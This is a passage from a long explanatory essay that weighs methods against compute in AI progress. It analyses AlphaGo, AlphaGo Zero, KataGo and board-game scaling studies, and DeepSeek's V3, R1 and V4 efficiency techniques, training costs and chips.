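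Whether the gain grows with compute is less certain. Nichol and Dhariwal found that diffusion models improve smoothly in quality as the networks and training runs get larger, while GANs are reputed to be hard to scale. Diffusion models were worse than GANs on large pictures in 2020 and better in 2021, but the 2021 models also had a better architecture and, on ImageNet, guidance. None of these papers reports training both kinds of model with a range of compute. The only comparison here with similar training compute is on the church pictures, where the compute-equivalent gain of diffusion over the best GAN was below 1 in 2020, even before counting the thousand passes per picture.

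## How much of AlphaGo was the combination of search and networks, and how much was compute?

AlphaGo is a program for the board game Go from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. It looks ahead through possible moves, as older game programs did, and uses neural networks to decide which moves to examine and how good the resulting positions are. Like a diffusion model, it runs its networks many times for each result, so compute matters during play as well as in training. DeepMind had plenty of compute, including a chip that other laboratories could not buy.

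### Computer Go before 2016

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points and try to surround territory. A program could play perfectly if it followed every line of play to its end, but there are too many lines to follow. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives some 10³⁶⁰ lines. Chess programs deal with a similar problem by stopping after a number of moves and scoring the position with a formula, but nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go.

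Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, evaluates a position using playouts instead of a formula. The program plays many quick games from the position to the end, choosing moves partly at random, and uses the share of wins as its estimate of the position's value. It spends more playouts on the moves that have done well so far. By 2015 the best such programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, ranked 6 dan on the online Go server KGS, a strong amateur level. Crazy Stone had beaten a professional in 2013, but only with a head start of four stones.

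Other researchers trained programs to predict the moves of expert players. Crazy Stone matched patterns of stones and picked the expert's move about 35% of the time. In 2014 Clark and Storkey reached 44.4% with a convolutional network, the type that AlexNet had made popular. Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver trained a similar network that, without looking ahead, won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source tree-search program. All four later worked on AlphaGo. Both parts of AlphaGo, the search and the networks, were therefore public less than a year before it beat Fan Hui.

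### How AlphaGo chooses a move

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a 13-layer policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. It learned from about 28 million positions in 160,000 games between strong players on the KGS Go server. The version AlphaGo used in matches predicted the human move 55.4% of the time.

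DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by having it play 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

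The third stage produced a value network, which takes a position and estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Training it on the human games failed because successive positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same result. The network memorised results, and its squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then had the improved policy network play 30 million more games against itself and took one position from each. This changed the error to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

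During a match the search builds a tree of possible continuations. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly chooses a branch until it reaches a position that it has not yet explored. The rule is to take the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + 5 · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, P(a) is the policy network's probability, N(a) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the number of visits to all the moves together. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has neglected. Suppose that the search has been through a position 100 times:

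| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 79 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.20 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.03 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Move A has the best average, but the search takes B because it has examined B much less. At the end of the branch, AlphaGo evaluates the new position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a very fast, crude policy plays the game out to a result z of 1 or −1. AlphaGo averages the two:

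V = 0.5 · v + 0.5 · z

If v is 0.4 and the playout ends in a loss, V is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. B's average falls from 0.20 to (19 × 0.20 − 0.3) / 20 = 0.175, and its bonus falls to 0.48. B's total of 0.65 is still above A's 0.61, so the next simulation tries B again. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaGo's search takes its move probabilities from the network that imitates humans, because the stronger self-play network did worse in that role. Silver and colleagues suggest the reason is that humans consider a more varied set of promising moves. Self-play therefore contributed to match play only through the value network.

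Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, points out that nearly all of AlphaGo's parts were standard. Convolutional networks, training by imitation, the self-play rule and tree search already existed, and the new idea was to put the networks inside the search. Dean also stresses the scale and the careful engineering.

### The parts alone and together

Silver and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing it. Versions without the policy network took their move probabilities from simple patterns of stones. Every version had five seconds per move on the same type of machine, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

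| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes | no | no (and no search) | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

The full program rated 474 points above the best pair of parts, winning 95% of its games against that pair, and more than 1,200 points above the best single part. Without the networks, the search engine was unremarkable, rating about 470 points below Crazy Stone, which scored 1,929 on an identical machine. Crazy Stone could not use the GPUs, however, so AlphaGo's 961-point lead over it reflects both AlphaGo's ability to use the available hardware and better play for the same amount of computation.

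The value network and the playouts seem to make different mistakes. The value network estimates how a game between strong players would end, while each playout follows one game to its actual end but with weak moves. AlphaGo could play with only one of them, but its rating fell by 474 Elo points without the value network and by 713 without the playouts.

Spreading the search over more machines helped much less. These tests allowed two seconds per move:

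| GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

The distributed version that played Fan Hui used 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs as the single-machine version. It rated 250 points higher and won 77% of its games against the single machine. Combining all three parts added nearly twice as much as that extra hardware, putting the full program 474 points above the version without the value network. If that version had gained no more from extra machines than the full program did, even 35 times the GPUs would not have closed the gap. Silver and colleagues did not test how that version scales, so it is an extrapolation to say the combination was worth more than 35 times the compute in play.

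It also leaves out the training that produced the value network. The single-machine AlphaGo was rated 2,890, about level with Fan Hui, whose rating of 2,908 anchored the scale. The extra machines probably turned an even match into a clear win, though Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

Compute limited the networks as well. Silver and colleagues tried a larger policy network that also averaged its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69% of its games against the network they used in matches when both played without search, but only 5% with search, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 4.8.

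### Human games, self-play games and chips

The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned partly from human games that already existed. Its policy network trained on KGS records, and its fast playout policy trained on 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. DeepMind also generated about 31 million self-play games. It used 50 GPUs to train the first policy network in three weeks, improve it in one day and train the value network in one week. That comes to about four GPU-years, not counting the compute used to generate the 30 million games that the value network learned from.

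The size of the networks and the number of training steps suggest that training AlphaGo took about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around 160 times as much as training AlexNet. Generating the 30 million self-play games took less than a fifth of that, because the program ran the policy network only once per move and did no search.

The fourth input was the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip that Google designed for neural networks. *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) announced that TPUs had run AlphaGo in the match against Lee Sedol and let it "look farther ahead between moves". Google had already used them in its data centres for more than a year. The first TPU was built specifically to run trained networks, according to TOP500's *Google reveals technical specs and business rationale for TPU processor*, so it suited match play much better than training.

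The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 176 GPUs, and the one that beat Lee Sedol five months later ran on 48 TPUs. The later version's Elo rating was 3,739, about 600 points higher, but its networks were also larger and had trained for longer, and its value network had learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search. DeepMind has not separated the effect of the chips from that of the other changes. AlphaGo reached professional strength on hardware that anyone could buy, but nobody knows whether it would have beaten Lee Sedol without the TPUs.

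### AlphaGo Zero: no human games, far more self-play

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a simpler and stronger program that starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. One network gives both move probabilities and a value, and the program uses no playouts.

The key change was using search during training. For each move in self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations, and the visit counts give better move probabilities than the network's own. The program then trains the network to match those probabilities and predict the game's winner. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 but the search spends 40% of its visits on it, the new target is 0.4. The improved network makes the next search better.

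After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs to its opponent's 48. A larger version that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185. Part of the improvement came from better networks. With the training data and thinking time per move fixed, replacing the old convolutional network with residual blocks, the subject of "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", added over 600 rating points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The residual network had over three times as many layers as the old one, so the two did not use equal compute in training.

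AlphaGo Zero no longer needed human games, but replacing them with self-play took far more compute. In three days it played 4.9 million games. At 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, that is about 1.2 trillion network evaluations, some 260 times as many as self-play for the 2016 value network needed. The total was roughly 2 × 10²² operations, nearly 300 times the compute of the entire 2016 training. Less than half a percent of it went to adjusting the network, and the rest went to playing games. Played one after another at 0.4 seconds per move, the games would have taken about nine years. The 40-day run used over ten times as much compute as the three-day run.

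This compute greatly reduced the search needed after training. Without search, the network of the 40-day version rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui with 176 GPUs. Five seconds of search on 4 TPUs added 2,130 points.

### KataGo: similar strength for a fiftieth of the compute

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, used 5,000 TPUs for several days in its main Go run, or about 41 TPU-years, according to Wu (2019), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years on Nvidia V100s. Wu, working at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo, which became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years. Both programs used the same type of GPU and ended with networks of the same size, so KataGo's gain was equivalent to using about 50 times as much compute.

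KataGo also learned only from self-play, starting from random moves. Its savings came from several changes to the training:

- **Cheaper games.** One game gives only one result for the value estimate to learn from, but deep searches give better targets for the move probabilities. KataGo searched deeply on a random quarter of the turns, at first with 600 simulations, and used 100 on the others. The average is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225, so the same compute produced about 2.7 times as many games, and still two thirds as many deep searches.
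- **Cleaner targets.** The search has to try some unlikely moves in case one turns out to be good. KataGo removed these forced visits from the training targets unless the move had proved its worth.
- **Information from the whole board.** Convolutional layers look at small neighbourhoods. Some of KataGo's layers also received averages and maximum values taken over the entire board.
- **More to predict.** The network also learned to predict the opponent's reply, the final score and the owner of each point. If a game was lost in one corner, the ownership target shows the network where it misjudged the position, while a bare "lost" does not.

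Some of these changes would work in other games, but the score and ownership targets and some of the extra inputs Wu added are specific to Go. Wu concludes that AlphaZero can succeed without game-specific knowledge but has not made that knowledge obsolete. Sutton likewise concedes in *The Bitter Lesson* that human knowledge helps when compute is fixed.

Developers then used the compute they had saved to make their programs stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested KataGo networks for weaknesses after they had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100-days, about 29 times as much as Wu's original run. Since November 2020, volunteers have contributed more than 59 million games to KataGo's public training run.

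### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength depends on both kinds of compute. Jones chose Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, because its board can be any size. On boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players, varying the width and depth of the network and the length of training. This took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

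Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, whatever the size of the board. Doubling the compute added about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Strength rose smoothly as compute increased.

Jones also varied the amount of search during play and found that ten times more training compute made up for about fifteen times less search. For example, a player that examines 60 positions per move could play equally well examining only 4 if it were trained with ten times the compute. Search uses compute on every move, while training happens only once, so the extra training saves compute overall for any program that plays many games.

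*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites Neumann and Gros, who found the same kind of steady improvement with compute in Connect Four and Pentago. In Go, *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that doubling the search still added about 200 points to its final model. The 2016 AlphaGo gained much less from extra machines, which works out to about 56 points per doubling. One possible reason is that parallel searches choose their branches before each other's results are available, which wastes some of the effort.

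These regularities are the strongest support that board games give the input-driven account, because they show that compute predicts strength when the method is fixed. But Jones did not vary the method, so the results don't measure how much a better one adds, and KataGo's factor of 50 shows that it can add a lot.

### Newer game programs

The combination of networks, search and self-play is still in use, and small teams can now afford it. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess player from random play in 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs, or 20 GPU-days. Training took about 100 billion simulations, less than a tenth of what AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used. Braun tested the finished player with different amounts of search:

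| Positions searched per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| none | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first hundred searches added about 800 rating points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added less than 140. The ratings come from matches against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, so they can't be compared with the Go ratings. Braun credits the whole system rather than any single technique, and reports that several plausible improvements to one part did not make the player stronger.

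AI has also succeeded at games with hidden information. In 2026, researchers from four American universities presented Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, in which players cannot see the identity of their opponent's pieces. It beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to 1, with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). It learned from 163 million games against itself, and its main advance was a second network that predicts the hidden pieces, so the program can search only plausible positions.

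### Is self-play just data that compute has bought?

A defender of the input-driven account can object that self-play turns compute into data. On this view, AlphaGo Zero could replace the human games without a new idea, given enough machines to produce better ones. DeepMind's statements give this some support. Andy Okun, reporting from a Go summit in China in May 2017, wrote that David Silver, the project's lead researcher, described AlphaGo's own games as the best data available because the program had become so strong. More than 99% of AlphaGo Zero's compute reportedly went into producing games, which also supports this view.

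Self-play games do require compute. AlphaGo is also good evidence for Sutton's claim that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the long run.

AlphaGo's self-play games are weak evidence that inputs alone explain its progress. Earlier programs, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned Go from self-play but reached only a weak amateur level. They had much less compute, but they also lacked deep networks and did not use search to improve their training targets. The quality of self-play data depends on the player that produces it and on what training extracts from each game. In 2016 DeepMind's networks learned from single moves that a policy chose without search, and in 2017 from the results of 1,600 simulations per move. KataGo later reached ELF's strength with about a fiftieth of the compute, so even if the games count as an input, methods differ greatly in how efficiently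 they turn compute into useful games.

Self-play also works for only a narrow range of problems. A program can generate Go games without limit because it can apply the rules exactly and compute who has won. Self-play could not have produced the captioned pictures that text-to-image models needed.

### Could others have done it, and does the gain grow?

Rivals had access to the data and to some of the hardware. The human games came from online servers, and AlphaGo running on one machine with eight GPUs won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Training used 50 GPUs, which a large technology company could supply but most university groups could not. But the match against Lee Sedol used chips that only Google had, and few organisations in 2017 could have matched the compute used for AlphaGo Zero. Two years later, Wu trained KataGo to a higher strength than ELF OpenGo on fewer than 30 GPUs.

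Somewhat older machines could have run AlphaGo's 2016 method, but not those of 2006, when tree search was new. Training would have taken more than two years on Krizhevsky's two graphics cards from 2012, or about a month on fifty such cards. Playing was harder on a CPU. At sixty times the GPU's 4.8 milliseconds, each evaluation of the policy network would take about 0.3 seconds, allowing about 17 evaluations in five seconds. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would have taken more than 600 years on Krizhevsky's computer.

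A chess experiment suggests that old hardware can play very well if the training is done on newer machines. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, adapted Stockfish to a 1995 desktop computer and estimated its rating at about 3,300, well above Garry Kasparov's 2,800. Of the 1,335 points that chess engines have gained since 1995, Carlini attributes 720 to better programs and the rest to faster hardware. However, the better programs include small neural networks for judging positions, which were a product of modern computing. The old computer could run these networks, but nobody in 1995 could have trained them in the same way.

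The gain from combining networks and search seems to grow with compute, at least at first. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo rated about 700 points above its search without networks, and with eight GPUs it rated about 1,400 points above. The two tests allowed different thinking times, so these figures are approximate. Returns from adding hardware during play fell sharply beyond eight GPUs, but returns from training compute did not, since each larger run of AlphaGo Zero and KataGo produced a stronger player. It is unknown whether KataGo's fiftyfold saving in training compute holds for much longer runs, because Wu measured it only at the strength that ELF had reached.

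## What did DeepSeek save, and what did it already have?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and lets anyone download its models. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model whose final training run used GPU time it valued at $5.6 million, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model about as good at mathematics as OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's market value then fell by almost $600 billion in one day, because many investors concluded that good models no longer needed so many chips. DeepSeek's technical reports describe each of its savings separately, so we can ask what each one saves and how much DeepSeek already had before the V3 run.

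### Compressing what attention has to remember

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step attention draws on all the earlier ones. Each earlier token has a key, which determines how relevant the token is to the new one, and a value, which is the content it passes on. The model stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text, and for long texts it often limits how many users one GPU can serve.

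V3 has 61 layers, and each layer has 128 attention "heads" working in parallel, with 128 numbers per key or value. The ordinary design would store, for each token in each layer,

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one compressed list of 512 numbers instead, and rebuilds every head's keys and values from it when needed. Another 64 numbers record the token's position, for a total of 576, which is 57 times fewer than in the ordinary design. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would need about 512 gigabytes in the ordinary design and 9 gigabytes in the compressed one. An H800, the Nvidia GPU that DeepSeek used, has 80 gigabytes of memory.

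However, the ordinary design is a weak baseline, because many models already let groups of heads share their keys and values. A model with eight shared sets stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. Compared with such a model, DeepSeek's compression reduces storage about 3.6-fold. Compression saves memory but adds calculation, because the model has to rebuild the keys and values. It therefore makes a model cheaper to use but does little to reduce the cost of training it.

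DeepSeek introduced this method with V2 in May 2024. It reported that, compared with its earlier 67-billion-parameter model, V2 had a 93% smaller cache, cost 42.5% less to train and generated up to 5.8 times as much text per second. One of V3's best-known savings therefore came from V2.

### Many small experts

The larger saving in training comes from the mixture of experts. Most of a Transformer's parameters are in its feedforward layers, which process each token separately. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaces the feedforward part with 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more that every token uses. A small routing calculation scores the 256 experts and sends each token to the eight with the highest scores. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so a token uses about 400 million of the layer's 11.3 billion feedforward parameters. Across the whole model, each token uses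 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters.

Google had trained large mixtures of experts by 2020. DeepSeek changed the design by making the experts smaller and more numerous, which allows more specialised combinations. A model that chooses 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of 64 takes the same amount of arithmetic but gives about 4.4 billion possible combinations.

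Routing can go wrong if a few experts attract most of the tokens, because the others then learn little and the GPUs holding them sit idle. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but this penalty competes with the goal of predicting text. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) instead describes adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score. Suppose expert A scores 0.60 for a token and expert B scores 0.59. If A has been overloaded and its bias is −0.02, while B's is +0.01, the router picks B, by 0.60 to 0.58. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount.

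The gain from this change is small. In test models with 1 billion parameters, the loss was 2.258 with a penalty that balances the experts within each passage of text and 2.253 with the bias. A penalty that balances them over the whole batch also reached 2.253. The improvement therefore came from balancing over more tokens, which lets experts specialise, and either the bias or the batch-wide penalty can do that.

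### Eight-bit arithmetic and slow connections

Most models of the time were trained with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers halves the memory needed to store them and can double the speed of matrix multiplication on chips that support it. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so a program must scale each list of values to make the largest one fit. If that value is 1,000, everything below about 0.002 becomes zero.

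DeepSeek scales the numbers in groups of 128, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test with random matrices. The training program therefore moves the partial sums to more precise registers after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept some sensitive parts of the model, including attention, in higher precision. In two trial runs of about a trillion tokens each, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in 16-bit training.

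A mixture of experts also slows training, because the experts are on different GPUs and every token's data has to travel to them and back. For V3, DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as calculation. Its program runs two batches through the model in opposite directions, so that the calculations for one overlap with the communication for the other. It also restricts each token to experts on at most four machines and reserves 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for moving data. Perfect overlap would nearly halve the training time without changing the number of FLOP, so a compute-equivalent gain would not include this saving.

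### Predicting two tokens at once

The fourth method trains V3 to predict the next two tokens at each point in a passage, instead of only the next one. A small additional module makes the second prediction using the main model's internal state. Training adds the error on that prediction to the loss with a weight of 0.3, later 0.1. After training, developers can discard the module or keep it to speed up text generation by guessing tokens ahead.

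DeepSeek tested this by training two pairs of models, with 16 and 229 billion parameters, on the same data with and without the module. With the module, the larger model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 44.5 to 53.7. A few lucky answers can noticeably shift the score on such a small test. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger model's score fell from 67.5 to 66.6, and the loss on ordinary text barely changed in either pair. DeepSeek later left the module out of pretraining for V4.1 and instead trained a separate one afterwards that only speeds up text generation.

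### How much cheaper was V3?

V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Computing the gradient takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the run took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By the same rule, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11.5 times as much as V3. Meta reported 30.8 million GPU-hours for the training, compared with 2.8 million for V3.

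*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the two models before any fine-tuning. V3 scored higher on most tests, including competition mathematics, where it scored 61.6 to Llama's 49.0. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training data, which probably explains part of its lead in those subjects. Llama was slightly better on a standard collection of ordinary text, with a loss of 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548, so the compute-equivalent gain measured on ordinary text is somewhat below 11.5. Meta had chosen a simple design to keep training stable, so Llama was not the most efficient model that DeepSeek's rivals could have built.

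### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. It multiplied the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
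| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

According to the report, this figure excludes earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and prices the GPUs as rentals, although DeepSeek owned them. At roughly $30,000 each, the 2,048 GPUs would have cost about $60 million. The table also understates the cost of the last stage, because V3's fine-tuning examples came partly from an internal version of R1 and an earlier DeepSeek model, whose training it does not count.

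The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H800's generation, some of them weaker models. That is about 24 times as many as the V3 run used. The firm estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed these estimates. High-Flyer had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the previous generation, before the United States restricted exports.

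Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 fit an existing trend. In his account, the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, for a few tens of millions of dollars, so a model of equal quality should have cost three or four times less by January 2025. V3 was also weaker, by his estimate equivalent to a factor of two in compute. A model about eight times cheaper would therefore have been normal, and Amodei thought V3 was on trend "at best".

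Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits Amodei's range for Claude. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and used the essay to defend export controls, and outsiders cannot check the cost or size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But his argument is consistent with ideas being important, since the trend comes largely from better methods and data. It implies only that DeepSeek was not unusually good at finding such improvements. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected cost reduction.

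### R1: reinforcement learning on an existing model

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first widely known model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish its method, but DeepSeek published the one it used to train R1, first in January 2025 and then in *Nature* that September (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

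The first experiment, R1-Zero, started from V3's base model, which had learned only to predict text. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, but no examples of good reasoning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

To turn rewards into updates, DeepSeek used its own method, group relative policy optimization. It compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

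A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four solutions is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right solution gets an advantage A of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right solution more probable and those of the others less so, within a limit on how much one update can change the model. Earlier methods trained a second network, usually as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. Comparing solutions within the group makes that network unnecessary.

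R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to check its own steps and try other approaches. However, its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. To train R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable solutions, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning.

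The *Nature* paper calculates R1's cost at the same assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800s, or about $202,000. Producing fine-tuning data cost $10,000 and training R1 another $82,000, for a total of $294,000. Together, these steps used about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3. The total excludes the cost of training V3, which the method needs as a starting point, and the preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller model.

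Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that moving to reasoning models improved results on certain benchmarks about as much as using ten times more pretraining compute. The gain does not extend to every task, and reasoning models cost more to run because they may write thousands of tokens where an ordinary model writes hundreds.

Pretraining with ten times V3's compute would have taken roughly 3 × 10²⁵ more FLOP. V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write a token, so reasoning that adds 7,500 tokens to an answer adds about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At that rate, the extra tokens would use up the saving after some 50 billion answers. The actual number would be higher, because developers usually use part of the extra pretraining compute to train a larger model, which needs more compute per token. Reasoning thus moves some compute from training to use, as tree search did in AlphaGo.

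Problems with known answers, and the verifiers that Morris credits for reasoning models, had been available to everyone for years. Cheap reinforcement learning also depended on a base model that could already solve some of the problems, because the model learns nothing from a group of four wrong solutions.

### Sparse attention

Longer answers made attention more expensive. With 128,000 tokens, each looking back at all earlier ones, a head compares about 8.2 billion pairs. V3.2, which DeepSeek introduced in experimental form in September 2025, makes most of these comparisons very cheaply. A small "indexer" scores each earlier token s for the current token t:

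score(t, s) = Σ w · max(0, q · k)

Here q and k are short lists of numbers that represent the two tokens, the weights w depend on the current token, and the sum runs over the indexer's heads. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. That leaves about 262 million full comparisons, 31 times fewer, although the indexer still scores every pair. DeepSeek more than halved its prices when it released the experimental version.

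V4, from April 2026, also compresses the cache across neighboring tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, some layers merge the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one and then select the most relevant merged entries (1,024 in the larger version). Other layers merge the entries of every 128 tokens into one and attend to all the merged entries. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer selects from 250,000 entries and the second reads about 7,800. Every layer also reads the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

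At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though it has more active parameters. The savings are smaller on short questions, where sparse attention has little to skip.

V4 also adopted Muon and DeepSeek's form of hyper-connections. Training became larger as well:

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training FLOP, estimated |
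|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last column uses the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and assumes that V4.1-Flash uses all 16 billion during training. V4-Flash beat V3.2's base model on most of DeepSeek's tests with about a third of the active parameters, although it did worse on some coding and mathematics tests. DeepSeek also trained it on more than twice as many tokens as V3, and chose them more carefully. DeepSeek used some of its savings to train V4-Pro, which took about three times as much compute as V3.

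### V4.1 and the price of reading

DeepSeek's newest report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is mainly about running a model as an agent more efficiently. An agent calls tools repeatedly, so it reads far more text than it writes. The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers build their long-range cache from the output of the lower 20, so most of a prompt has to pass through only the lower layers. This nearly halves the computation needed for reading. Other layers reuse one another's caches, and the cache stores each number in 4 bits.

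The long-range cache now takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. That is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's cache and 1/437 the size of the one in DeepSeek's first model. Extending the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation needed to write each token by only a quarter.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also reports that its base model matches V4-Pro's on knowledge, reasoning and coding, and scores 5–10% higher on held-out tests. By the estimates in the table, it used less than half the training compute. But it also trained on a third more tokens, and DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better data. The later stages of training introduced no new algorithm. The substantial changes were all in the data, with tasks and practice environments produced automatically and in greater numbers. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the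 effect of the architecture.

DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that it would phase out V4-Pro and send its users' requests to the smaller model until V4.1-Pro arrives. Franzen (2026), covering the launch for VentureBeat, reported that early outside evidence suggested better value for money but not a clear lead in ability. Off-peak prices are $0.60 per million tokens written, $0.15 per million read, and $0.003 per million read from the cache.

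### Huawei's chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, and a year later the restrictions covered the H800 too. DeepSeek has since adapted its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. It tested V4's method for overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware and found general speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times over strong conventional programs.

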